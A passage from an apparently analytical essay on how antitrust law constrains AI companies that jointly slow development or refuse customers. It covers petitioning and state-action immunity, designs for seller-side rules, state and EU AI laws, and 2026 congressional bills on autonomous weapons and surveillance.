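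His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give an outside team, such as the evaluation group METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this would be "legally challenging, and will require government support".
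- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

For the second step, Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver, so that competitors could hold certain conversations about safety without the talks themselves creating a legal problem. As Constantin describes the terms, governments would have to permit the talks but would not have to take part.

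Permission to talk covers less than the plan needs. It would let companies compare safety practices and discuss possible limits. But an agreement to train more slowly would limit output, which courts may treat as per se illegal. A waiver for the discussions alone would leave the companies at legal risk once they reached such an agreement.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier", and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centers, so Musk had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

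ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is probably right about the outside evaluators, because OpenAI may decide on its own to let them into its offices, and doing so does not by itself reduce what it sells. His position is much riskier for limits on the pace of development, which would make sense for most companies only if competitors accepted them too.

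Companies would also rely on the evaluators to check each other's promises, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they could do the job. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. He asks who would pay AI evaluators. If the labs' own backers paid them as much as lab engineers, they would not be independent. If they earned a fifth as much, the good ones would soon apply for jobs at the lab. His objection applies to any agreement that companies police themselves, even one with full antitrust immunity, but it is less of a problem for a law with a public inspector.

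### How Washington answered

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded within three days. Speaking at Georgetown University, he said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for many regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of the combination. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy. Still, he leads one of the two agencies that would have to approve a letter or write guidance. The administration also called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shield their business from competitors, and Trump objected to the idea of a slowdown.

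Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but it applies more to some requests than to others. An exemption plus a costly licensing system could let a few companies limit output while the law kept newcomers away. An exemption only for sharing evidence of dangerous model behavior would give companies much less market power.

Some members of Congress were more willing. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense policy bill. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, were behind the effort. The exemption appears not to have survived the negotiations that followed, and Congress had enacted nothing when the dispute became public in mid-September. Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, so senators could try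 again. Their effort suggests that the idea has support from both parties and, since it came months before Amodei's essay, did not begin as a response to the September panic.

Antitrust experts mostly preferred a smaller step than an exemption. In the survey the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published on November 17, several opponents of an exemption suggested a business review letter or an FTC advisory opinion, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Another thought a standard-setting organization could handle safety within existing law. One respondent doubted that today's agencies would do the job well.

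Another respondent objected that any approval based on safety may conflict with *Professional Engineers*. The respondent also argued that if the agencies made an exception for AI safety, they would soon face requests to balance competition against other social goals. This respondent still favored guidance, because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

Hanley and Rao reject the exemption, but they proposed a way for the companies to structure safety discussions as a stopgap until Washington provides real leadership. They see government regulation as the real answer, which is close to what OpenAI said in June. One of the Chamber's respondents reached a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that developers lack the incentive to keep AI safe and that the government should regulate them before harm occurs.

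### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On September 18, six days after the essay, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in federal court in Northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI) of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which they say made their subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

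*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from public statements. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

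The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver against the companies. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need one. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's statement shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that the later statements show they went ahead anyway. A company that publicly asks for permission and then acts before getting it therefore gives potential plaintiffs evidence.

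This evidence does not establish an agreement to slow down. Altman publicly matched a commitment to admit evaluators, but his agreement that the industry should slow down was an opinion. OpenAI had its own reasons to be cautious after a serious security failure. Like the film distributors who each turned down the cinema in Baltimore, it can argue that it would have acted the same way whatever its competitors did. Lehane's remark is the most damaging evidence because it confirms direct contact between competitors. It also dates that contact to several weeks before mid-September, roughly when OpenAI announced that it would slow Astra. The companies may have discussed only evaluators and testing, but a judge who finds the complaint plausible could let the plaintiffs demand internal emails.

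The plaintiffs would also have to prove that subscribers lost something. If AI improves quickly anyway, the plaintiffs will struggle to show how much better the product would otherwise have been. No ruling in the case has been reported.

According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to the companies regulating each other, but not to them asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

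### Would a waiver cover refusing a customer?

The 2026 proposals all concerned how fast companies develop AI and how they make it safe. Amodei's essay does not ask for companies to be allowed to jointly refuse a customer. His "common safety standards" could in theory include a list of forbidden uses, but US courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and a lawyer would not rely on that phrase to defend a boycott of the Pentagon. The senators' exemption was also narrow, and they are unlikely to have used the defense bill to let suppliers boycott the Defense Department. Congress would have to explicitly permit joint refusals, and it ruled out boycotts in both the 1990 television act and the 2015 cybersecurity act.

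The two kinds of agreement also need different levels of participation. An agreement on pace can do some good even if a company stays out, as in Gan's model of racing labs, but a joint refusal needs every company able to do the work. An exemption cannot make anyone join, and a company that sees nothing wrong with the use would still rather take the contract.

An exemption would help most when all the companies would prefer that the sale not happen but none trusts the others to refuse it. The exemption would let them turn a promise into an enforceable contract. In the earlier example, each of the two companies bears a cost of 120 from the sale (h). If one sells while the other holds back, the seller gains 80 and the other loses 150. A contract that made the seller repay that loss would leave the seller 70 worse off, so both companies would keep their word without a regulator.

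The contract works only if the victim is likely to find out. If the chance of discovery is q, selling costs 150q on average, which exceeds the gain of 80 only when q is above about 53%. If the chance is one in five, the payment has to exceed 400, like the fine in the earlier example. A legislature can set a fine that high, but two companies could not easily write such a payment into their agreement, because courts generally refuse to enforce a contract clause that demands far more than the actual loss.

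Embedded evaluators might raise the chance of discovery, but they are better suited to monitoring the pace of development. An evaluator working inside a lab can see a large training run, but may learn only that the lab has signed a classified contract, not how an intelligence agency uses the model.

A larger obstacle is that companies would need the government's permission to refuse the government together. A joint refusal to sell to companies tied to China would serve a policy that US officials already support, and section 708 might cover it, although a ban on such sales would be simpler. The government could also sponsor an agreement to cut off customers who use models for cyberattacks. But if Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to jointly refuse mass surveillance work, they would have to ask the Justice Department for a letter, or the President for a section 708 agreement, that let them withhold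 a service from the President's own agencies. An administration that had just told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because of the company's limits would be very unlikely to grant either one. Congress could overrule the administration with an exemption, but if it were willing to do that, it could ban the surveillance directly.

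## Lobbying for a law instead of agreeing

Competing AI companies may jointly ask Congress to ban mass surveillance with AI, even though an agreement among themselves not to supply it could well break antitrust law. Under a doctrine called petitioning immunity, lobbying the government does not violate antitrust law, even when competitors do it together and for selfish reasons. In practice, the government has to make the rule itself, and the companies must not start carrying it out by agreement before it does.

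### The railroads and the truckers

The doctrine comes from a fight over freight in Pennsylvania, where trucks were taking long-distance business from the railroads. In response, 24 eastern railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign for lower weight limits, higher taxes on heavy trucks and stricter enforcement. The firm passed off much of its material as the views of independent citizens' groups. According to the truckers, the campaign persuaded the governor to veto a bill that would have let them carry heavier loads. The truckers sued, and the trial court found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy them as competitors.

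The Supreme Court ruled for the railroads anyway in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). It reasoned that elected officials cannot represent people who are not free to state their wishes, and that reading the Sherman Act differently might violate the constitutional right to petition. It added that people who hope to profit from a law probably supply much of the information that governments need. The railroads' motive therefore made no legal difference, and neither did their deception, though the Court called it reprehensible. The Court left an exception for a campaign that is a "mere sham" to hide direct interference with a competitor's business.

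In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to lobbying the executive branch. A miners' union and several large coal companies had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. They had also urged the authority to buy less coal in sales exempt from the wage rule. A small mine owner said the aim was to drive firms like his out of business. The Court held that these joint efforts were lawful even if that was the aim, and that he could not collect damages for the Secretary's actions. But it refused to protect an alleged private agreement between the union and the large companies to impose the same wages on other coal companies.

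*Pennington* is useful to AI companies because the Tennessee Valley Authority was a government buyer, like the Pentagon. Several developers could probably have joined OpenAI's February 2026 request that the Pentagon offer every AI company the same terms. Lawyers still dispute how far the immunity extends when the government acts as a customer, so a joint request for a general policy would be safer than a joint negotiation over one contract.

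### Refusing while asking

The immunity does not cover competitors who stop selling to get the law they want. The lawyers in Washington refused to defend poor people until the city paid more, and they argued that their boycott was a form of petitioning. According to Middle Tennessee State University's account of the case, Justice Stevens answered that the railroads had asked the government to impose a restraint, whereas the lawyers had imposed one themselves to obtain legislation. AI companies may therefore ask together for a ban on mass surveillance, but they may not jointly withhold their models until Congress passes one.

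An industry that writes its own rule, expecting governments to adopt it, also takes a risk. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments turn into law with little or no change. In 1980 a manufacturer asked the association to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires, a competitor to steel tubing. The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. They spent more than $100,000, and group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

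In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected an argument by the country's largest producer of steel tubing for electrical wires that influencing an association's safety code was a way of petitioning the governments that adopted it. No government had given the association authority, and people with a financial interest in the result had decided what the code would say. The jury had found that the company acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but still awarded $3.8 million, before tripling, for the harm the code did apart from its adoption by governments. Justice White, dissenting, objected that people who write useful safety codes would now have to fear antitrust lawsuits.

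The majority accepted that safety codes can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and their procedures keep interested members from biasing the result. That reasoning would help defend a code on how to test models, but much less so a code naming customers to refuse, because AI companies would still be agreeing not to sell. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in a later brief that petitioning immunity does not cover agreements to limit output. The legal handbook chapter *What encompasses petitioning?* also cites a 2006 appeals court ruling that anticompetitive action is not protected if companies take it before the government adopts their standard.

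AI companies came close to the line between lobbying together and agreeing among themselves in June 2026. Paul Lekas, who handles public policy for a trade group representing leading AI companies, said the industry was preparing "a coordinated push for an actual framework", according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). He warned that if the companies could not agree on a standardized approach to safety, the government would keep treating them unpredictably. The companies are allowed to agree on an approach to propose to Washington, but if they also agree to follow it before it becomes law, and it involves turning customers away, petitioning immunity will probably not protect that part of the agreement.

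### Why obeying a law is not a conspiracy

When a ban requires every covered company to refuse the same customer, the result can look like a boycott. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). Voters in Berkeley, California, had approved rent ceilings on about 23,000 homes, and landlords argued that this was price fixing. The Court accepted that landlords would have broken the law if they had agreed among themselves to hold rents down, even out of concern for their tenants, and that the ordinance would affect rents in much the same way. But it held that Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and that landlords don't make one by obeying the same ordinance.

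Competitors that all turn down a profitable contract can have trouble proving that they didn't agree to refuse it. A statute that makes the contract illegal solves this problem because it is enough to explain each refusal.

However, the government has to make the decision itself. California once required wine producers and wholesalers to file price schedules with the state, and punished wholesalers who sold for less. It charged Midcal Aluminum, a wholesaler, with selling 27 cases of wine below the prices in E. & J. Gallo Winery's schedule. The state did not set the prices or check whether they were reasonable.

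In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980), the Supreme Court held that this system violated the Sherman Act. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about California's program for marketing raisins, the Court had held that the act does not apply to a state's own regulation. This is called state-action immunity. Under *Midcal*, private companies that restrict competition under a state program share the immunity only on two conditions:

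- The state has clearly stated a policy of restricting competition in this way.
- The state actively supervises how the companies carry it out.

California met the policy condition but not the supervision condition. The Court refused to let a state protect private price fixing with a "gauzy cloak" of state involvement.

Even a state agency run by competitors can fail this test. Six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board were for practicing dentists elected by other dentists. When dentists complained that unlicensed providers were whitening teeth for less, the board sent at least 47 letters telling the providers or their suppliers to stop, and the unlicensed services disappeared. The Supreme Court held in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) that the board needed active supervision and had none. A supervisor must review the substance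 of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the market. It is not enough that the state could have stepped in.

Suppose California set up a board of frontier developers' safety staff to decide which customers were too dangerous, and the board told smaller developers to stop serving them. This board would closely resemble the dental board, and it would still need state supervision even if its members were sincerely worried about safety. The companies would be on much safer legal ground if the legislature named the forbidden use, or if public officials with no stake in the market approved each decision.

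State-action immunity protects state programs. Congress can override the Sherman Act by statute, but informal encouragement from federal officials does not override it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline to support prices argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled that tacit approval gave them no immunity. A phone call from the White House asking AI companies to hold back would give little legal protection to companies that then agreed to do so.

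### Four designs for a seller-side rule

A rule for sellers can depend on the customer's purpose, the customer's identity, the seller's checks or the model's abilities. The choice determines which refusals the rule makes possible.

| Design | Trigger | Who checks | Who escapes | What the seller must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned use | What the customer wants to do | A regulator or court, mostly afterwards | Customers who hide their purpose, and agencies the law exempts | That use, for every customer |
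| Banned customer list | Who the customer is | Officials who maintain the list | Front companies and buyers not yet on the list | Listed customers, whatever the use |
| Duty to screen | Warning signs about the customer | The seller, under inspection | Customers of sellers with no such duty | Customers who fail the check |
| Testing before release | What the model can do | Evaluators and an agency | Developers below the threshold or abroad | Everyone, until the model passes |

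**Banning a use** comes closest to the limits that Anthropic wanted in its Pentagon contract. But a seller may not know what its customer is doing, and Anthropic did not know what its military users were doing. If the law punishes only sellers who know about a violation, sellers have a reason not to look. If it punishes every seller whose model a customer misuses, cautious companies will turn away hospitals, police departments or security researchers whose work resembles the banned use.

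US chip export controls are the best model for **a banned customer list**. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations that may not receive certain American goods without a license, and separate rules since October 2022 have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Willful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. Nvidia does not have to decide whether a listed Chinese laboratory is dangerous or worry that AMD, another American chipmaker, will lawfully take the order.

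Smugglers get around the controls, though. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving a network that had illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Officials can also loosen the controls, and a company that relies on a list then loses its reason to refuse. That same month President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds.

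**A duty to screen customers** would work like the rules for banks, which must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Screening suits dangers from people whom no official could have listed in advance. But it leaves the judgment with each seller, so a customer whom Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI. A law could close this gap by making one seller's rejection binding on the others, but that would give private companies the kind of power over a market that the dental board had, unless a public official reviewed their decisions.

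Anthropic (2026) proposed **testing before release** in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published with Amodei's June essay. The proposal would cover developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for the four risks Amodei listed, from biological weapons to automated AI research, and publish the results. They would also have to give an independent evaluator their unredacted risk reports and access to their best models, and the evaluator would publish its own review.

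Anthropic offered several ways to enforce this and suggested that governments might start with a light one. Under the strongest, an agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already on sale. OpenAI's rival proposal, published eight days earlier, does not let the evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government must approve any private assessors and always keep the power to act when they fail.

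Companies could shop around for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggested that an agency rate evaluators on rigor and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund. This partly answers Karpf's question about who would pay the people who check the labs, though the money would still come from the industry.

A testing law of this kind would let a company hold back an unsafe model without a competitor releasing one instead. The four risks do not include mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so a model that is very good at tracking millions of people could still pass every test. The law would therefore not have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

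### What current laws require

American state laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require companies to refuse any particular customer, use or model. But the state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework.

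That lets a company bind itself in a small way. It could write into its framework that it will not release a model with certain dangerous abilities, and then tell an impatient customer that releasing it would be illegal. But the company can later rewrite the framework, and its competitors do not have to make the same promise. In the two-company model, SB 53 raises the penalty for breaking a promise but does not reduce the disadvantage of being the only company to make one.

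New York nearly went further. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped the ban and moved close to California's law. Amodei describes SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 all as transparency laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that through June 2026 the strictest state proposals had failed while those resembling existing industry practice had passed. A law that requires companies to do roughly what they already do cannot make them turn down a customer they would otherwise serve.

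The European Union's AI Act requires AI companies to refuse some customers. Since February 2025 it has banned marketing or using AI in the EU for certain practices, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring employees' emotions at work. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company asked to build an emotion detector for a European call center can refuse, knowing that nobody else can legally build it either.

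The EU AI Act would not have settled a dispute like Anthropic's, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places but not the sale of the technology, and it allows exceptions such as searches for missing people. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This resembles the blocking power Anthropic proposed, but it applies mainly after release.

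### Sellers outside the law

Open-weight models are the main source of leakage from a seller-side rule. Their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Once someone has downloaded a model, nobody can screen them as a customer or take the model back.

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed models by about three months on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six months. In October, Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a longer gap for hacking ability.

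How much a rule achieves despite this depends on the use. Six months is valuable against cyberattacks, because software companies can find and fix many flaws before attackers get a comparable tool. A police agency that wants to combine phone records and camera footage loses much less, since it does not need the newest model and can wait three months. The Pentagon is unlikely to trust a Chinese model with classified work, but it could run an American open-weight model on its own computers without being restricted by a supplier's usage policy.

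Leakage also weakens the usual inference from industry support. In the earlier example, two companies with an h of 120 lose 35 each on average when they compete for the contract. Suppose a law forbids both to sell, and the customer always downloads an open-weight model instead. If each company then loses less than 35, both still prefer the law, even though all of the refused business has leaked and the surveillance goes ahead. Their loss could easily be that small, because a customer who uses a free model gives no revenue to a direct competitor. Companies may therefore sincerely support a ban that only protects them from each other.

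Amodei has rejected a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. He conceded that a ban would shield Anthropic from competition, but argued that it would not address the real threat, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He instead asked for tighter controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, action against companies that train models on the outputs of stronger ones, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

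Controls on chips and copying would weaken sellers outside the law, and the tests would bring more sellers under it. In his June essay, Amodei also wanted democracies to share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. A tested model would then face fewer untested competitors. But tests in democratic countries would not stop a developer in China from publishing its weights, so the plan's value depends heavily on whether chip controls keep foreign developers well behind. The gap is three months, so the controls do not seem to have done this yet, although the gap might be smaller without them.

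### When officials decide case by case

Two American developers have already had to limit their sales because the government ordered or pressed them to. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit models for a 30-day review before release. Ten days later the White House imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model, Sol, to roughly 20 government-approved partners.

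On June 26 the government let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and officials did not explain why. By November Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public.

The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, quoted an unnamed AI executive who called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, blamed the government for dismissing the risks earlier, which had left it without experts or preparation. Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, called the government's concerns legitimate but thought it was probably overreacting.

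A control on one company's model doesn't solve the problem that leads companies to ask for regulation, even if officials were right to worry about these models. When officials block one model and leave a similar one on sale, the blocked company loses customers just as it would if it alone had refused to sell to them.

Discretion also gives competitors a way to hurt each other. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models. Its chief executive's warning may have been entirely about security, and nothing in the reporting shows otherwise. But under *Noerr* and *Pennington*, even a warning meant to harm a competitor would not violate antitrust law if it was a genuine attempt to influence the government. Such warnings become more useful to competitors as officials gain more freedom to block models.

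Amodei wanted any blocking power to include protection against political favoritism, and Anthropic's framework lists several safeguards that legislators could combine. The agency might have to ask a court to impose a penalty, with a fast track or temporary orders for imminent dangers. It would have to treat models of equal ability alike, and developers could seek quick judicial review of its decisions. It might also be allowed to act only on specified violations, such as missing reports, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger.

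The drawback of this last safeguard is that the agency could not block a model on the ground that the developer and its evaluator had both underestimated a risk. It could object only that the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access. Legislators who restrict officials in this way are relying on the evaluators instead, so how evaluators are chosen and paid matters much more.

Officials' unpredictable use of power can also discourage companies from asking for a better rule. Industry representatives told Politico in June that they feared export controls or other retaliation if they lobbied the White House too hard. Petitioning immunity protects them from antitrust lawsuits, but not from retaliation by officials. The First Amendment gives them some protection, as Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic showed, but a company would have to prove that officials acted out of resentment, which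 is hard when a security decision comes without an explanation.

### Asking a court for the ban

A court could also bind several companies at once. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

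If the plaintiffs won, the five companies would have to stop together, and obeying the court order would not be a conspiracy, just as obeying Berkeley's rent ceilings was not. But the order would bind only the companies in the case, so Amazon and every foreign developer could continue. The plaintiffs also face difficulty establishing their right to sue. California lets private parties sue under its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property through the practice, and most of the harm these plaintiffs fear lies in the future.

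A settlement would be legally riskier for the companies than a judgment. In 1998 the largest cigarette manufacturers settled lawsuits by 46 states, and a wholesaler later sued, claiming that the terms worked as a cartel. A federal appeals court held in 2001 that the manufacturers did not qualify for state-action immunity because the states supervised them too little. It held that petitioning immunity still protected them because they had negotiated the deal with governments. AI companies that settled with nonprofit groups by jointly promising to slow down would not be negotiating with a government, so a customer could argue that the settlement was an agreement between competitors.

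## Laws that limit the government as a customer

A company that fears what its own government will do with a model needs a rule that restricts the government as a buyer. Such rules are hard to get, because the government would be restricting itself. The Pentagon wrote its own policy on autonomous weapons and can change it, and its leaders can approve exceptions. The Pentagon can also punish a seller who objects, as it did with Anthropic.

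Congress writes the statutes that govern how the Pentagon buys and uses AI, and courts can hold the Pentagon to them. A statute helps a seller more than a rule the Pentagon sets for itself, which helps little because the Pentagon can repeal it. However, the President can veto the bill, and the Pentagon's lawyers will interpret the statute, often in secret.

### One rule for every seller

If Congress barred the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance, the ban would apply whichever company's model the Pentagon used, so no competitor could take the business that Anthropic turned down. Anthropic would no longer need to refuse this use itself, so officials could not punish it for refusing.

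A law that bans only certain uses can also let the companies keep the rest of the work. In the two-company example, a ban on the whole sale left each company with 0. But Anthropic objected to only two of the Pentagon's uses for Claude. If a statute bans those uses and the contract is still worth 200, the seller's own cost (h) falls from 120 to 0. The companies then compete for work that neither objects to, and each averages 25, compared with −35 with no law.

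If the Pentagon secretly breaks the law with probability v, the company that wins the contract has an expected loss of 120v, and each company's expected payoff is 25 − 60v. The companies do better under this law than under a ban on the whole contract if v is below about 42%, and better than under no law unless the Pentagon is certain to break it.

The bills that senators introduced in 2026 cover the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency (NSA), but not the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement. A developer that refused surveillance work for those two agencies would still lose it to a competitor.

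### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator is watching and can stop.

The directive allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use in the field. Some types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approval requirement when the military need is urgent.

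The department enforces the directive itself. It must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, and Lawfare reports that the 2026 defense act gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the department's legal analysis. But Congress does not have to approve a change. Hegseth's January order requiring suppliers to accept any lawful use already implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

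### What Congress proposed

The main proposals would turn parts of this policy into law and add limits on surveillance.

| Measure | Lethal force | Surveillance in the United States | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (in force) | Appropriate human judgment | Not covered | Internal reviews |
| Slotkin bill | Appropriate human judgment and supervision, unless the secretary waives it | No AI monitoring without a legal basis specific to the person | Written waivers and notice to Congress |
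| Schiff bill | A named commander has the final say | Some uses barred | Records of decisions and protection for whistleblowers |
| Senate defense bill | Appropriate human judgment, with a means of stopping the weapon | No AI monitoring or profiling of individuals | Testing and a register of incidents |

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, less than three weeks after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. It would stop the Pentagon from "firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization", according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). The bill's wording is looser. Responsible Statecraft quotes it as barring autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which is nearly the directive's phrase. A commander could argue that a weapon meets that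 standard even if nobody authorizes individual shots.

Only the secretary of defense could waive the bill's limit on autonomous killing, in writing and without delegating the decision, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). The head of the department that wants the weapon would therefore decide whether to waive the limit. Congress would get an unclassified notice within five days, but the department could put important details in a classified annex. The bill's ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is firmer, because it reserves that decision to the President, according to Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026).

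Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who also helped seek the antitrust exemption Gold reported on, introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act on June 8. The bill would require the Pentagon to name an accountable commander for every engagement involving an AI-enabled weapon, and that commander would have to keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", according to The Debrief. It also covers systems that only identify, recommend or rank targets. This coverage matters for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models are more likely to help choose a target than to steer a missile. Gizmodo reports that the military would also have to keep detailed records of how it selected targets, so that others could review the decisions later.

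Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a stricter nuclear rule that would ban using AI to target nuclear weapons as well as to launch them. Her bill would also prohibit developing "offensive" fully autonomous weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). The word "offensive" leaves room for defensive weapons.

### The defense authorization bill

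Senators wanted their limits in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 because Congress passes such an act every year, while a stand-alone bill can wait in committee for years. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. The Arms Control Association found that the draft's AI provisions largely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them. Slotkin told NOTUS that including such provisions showed real agreement between the parties on "reasonable and not overly dictatorial limits".

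The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail about what it requires. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it to manual control, and the weapon must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so a future secretary could not simply drop it. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

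Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association considers these protections less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Anthropic would have got a weapons rule that bound everyone but allowed much of what its contract had forbidden.

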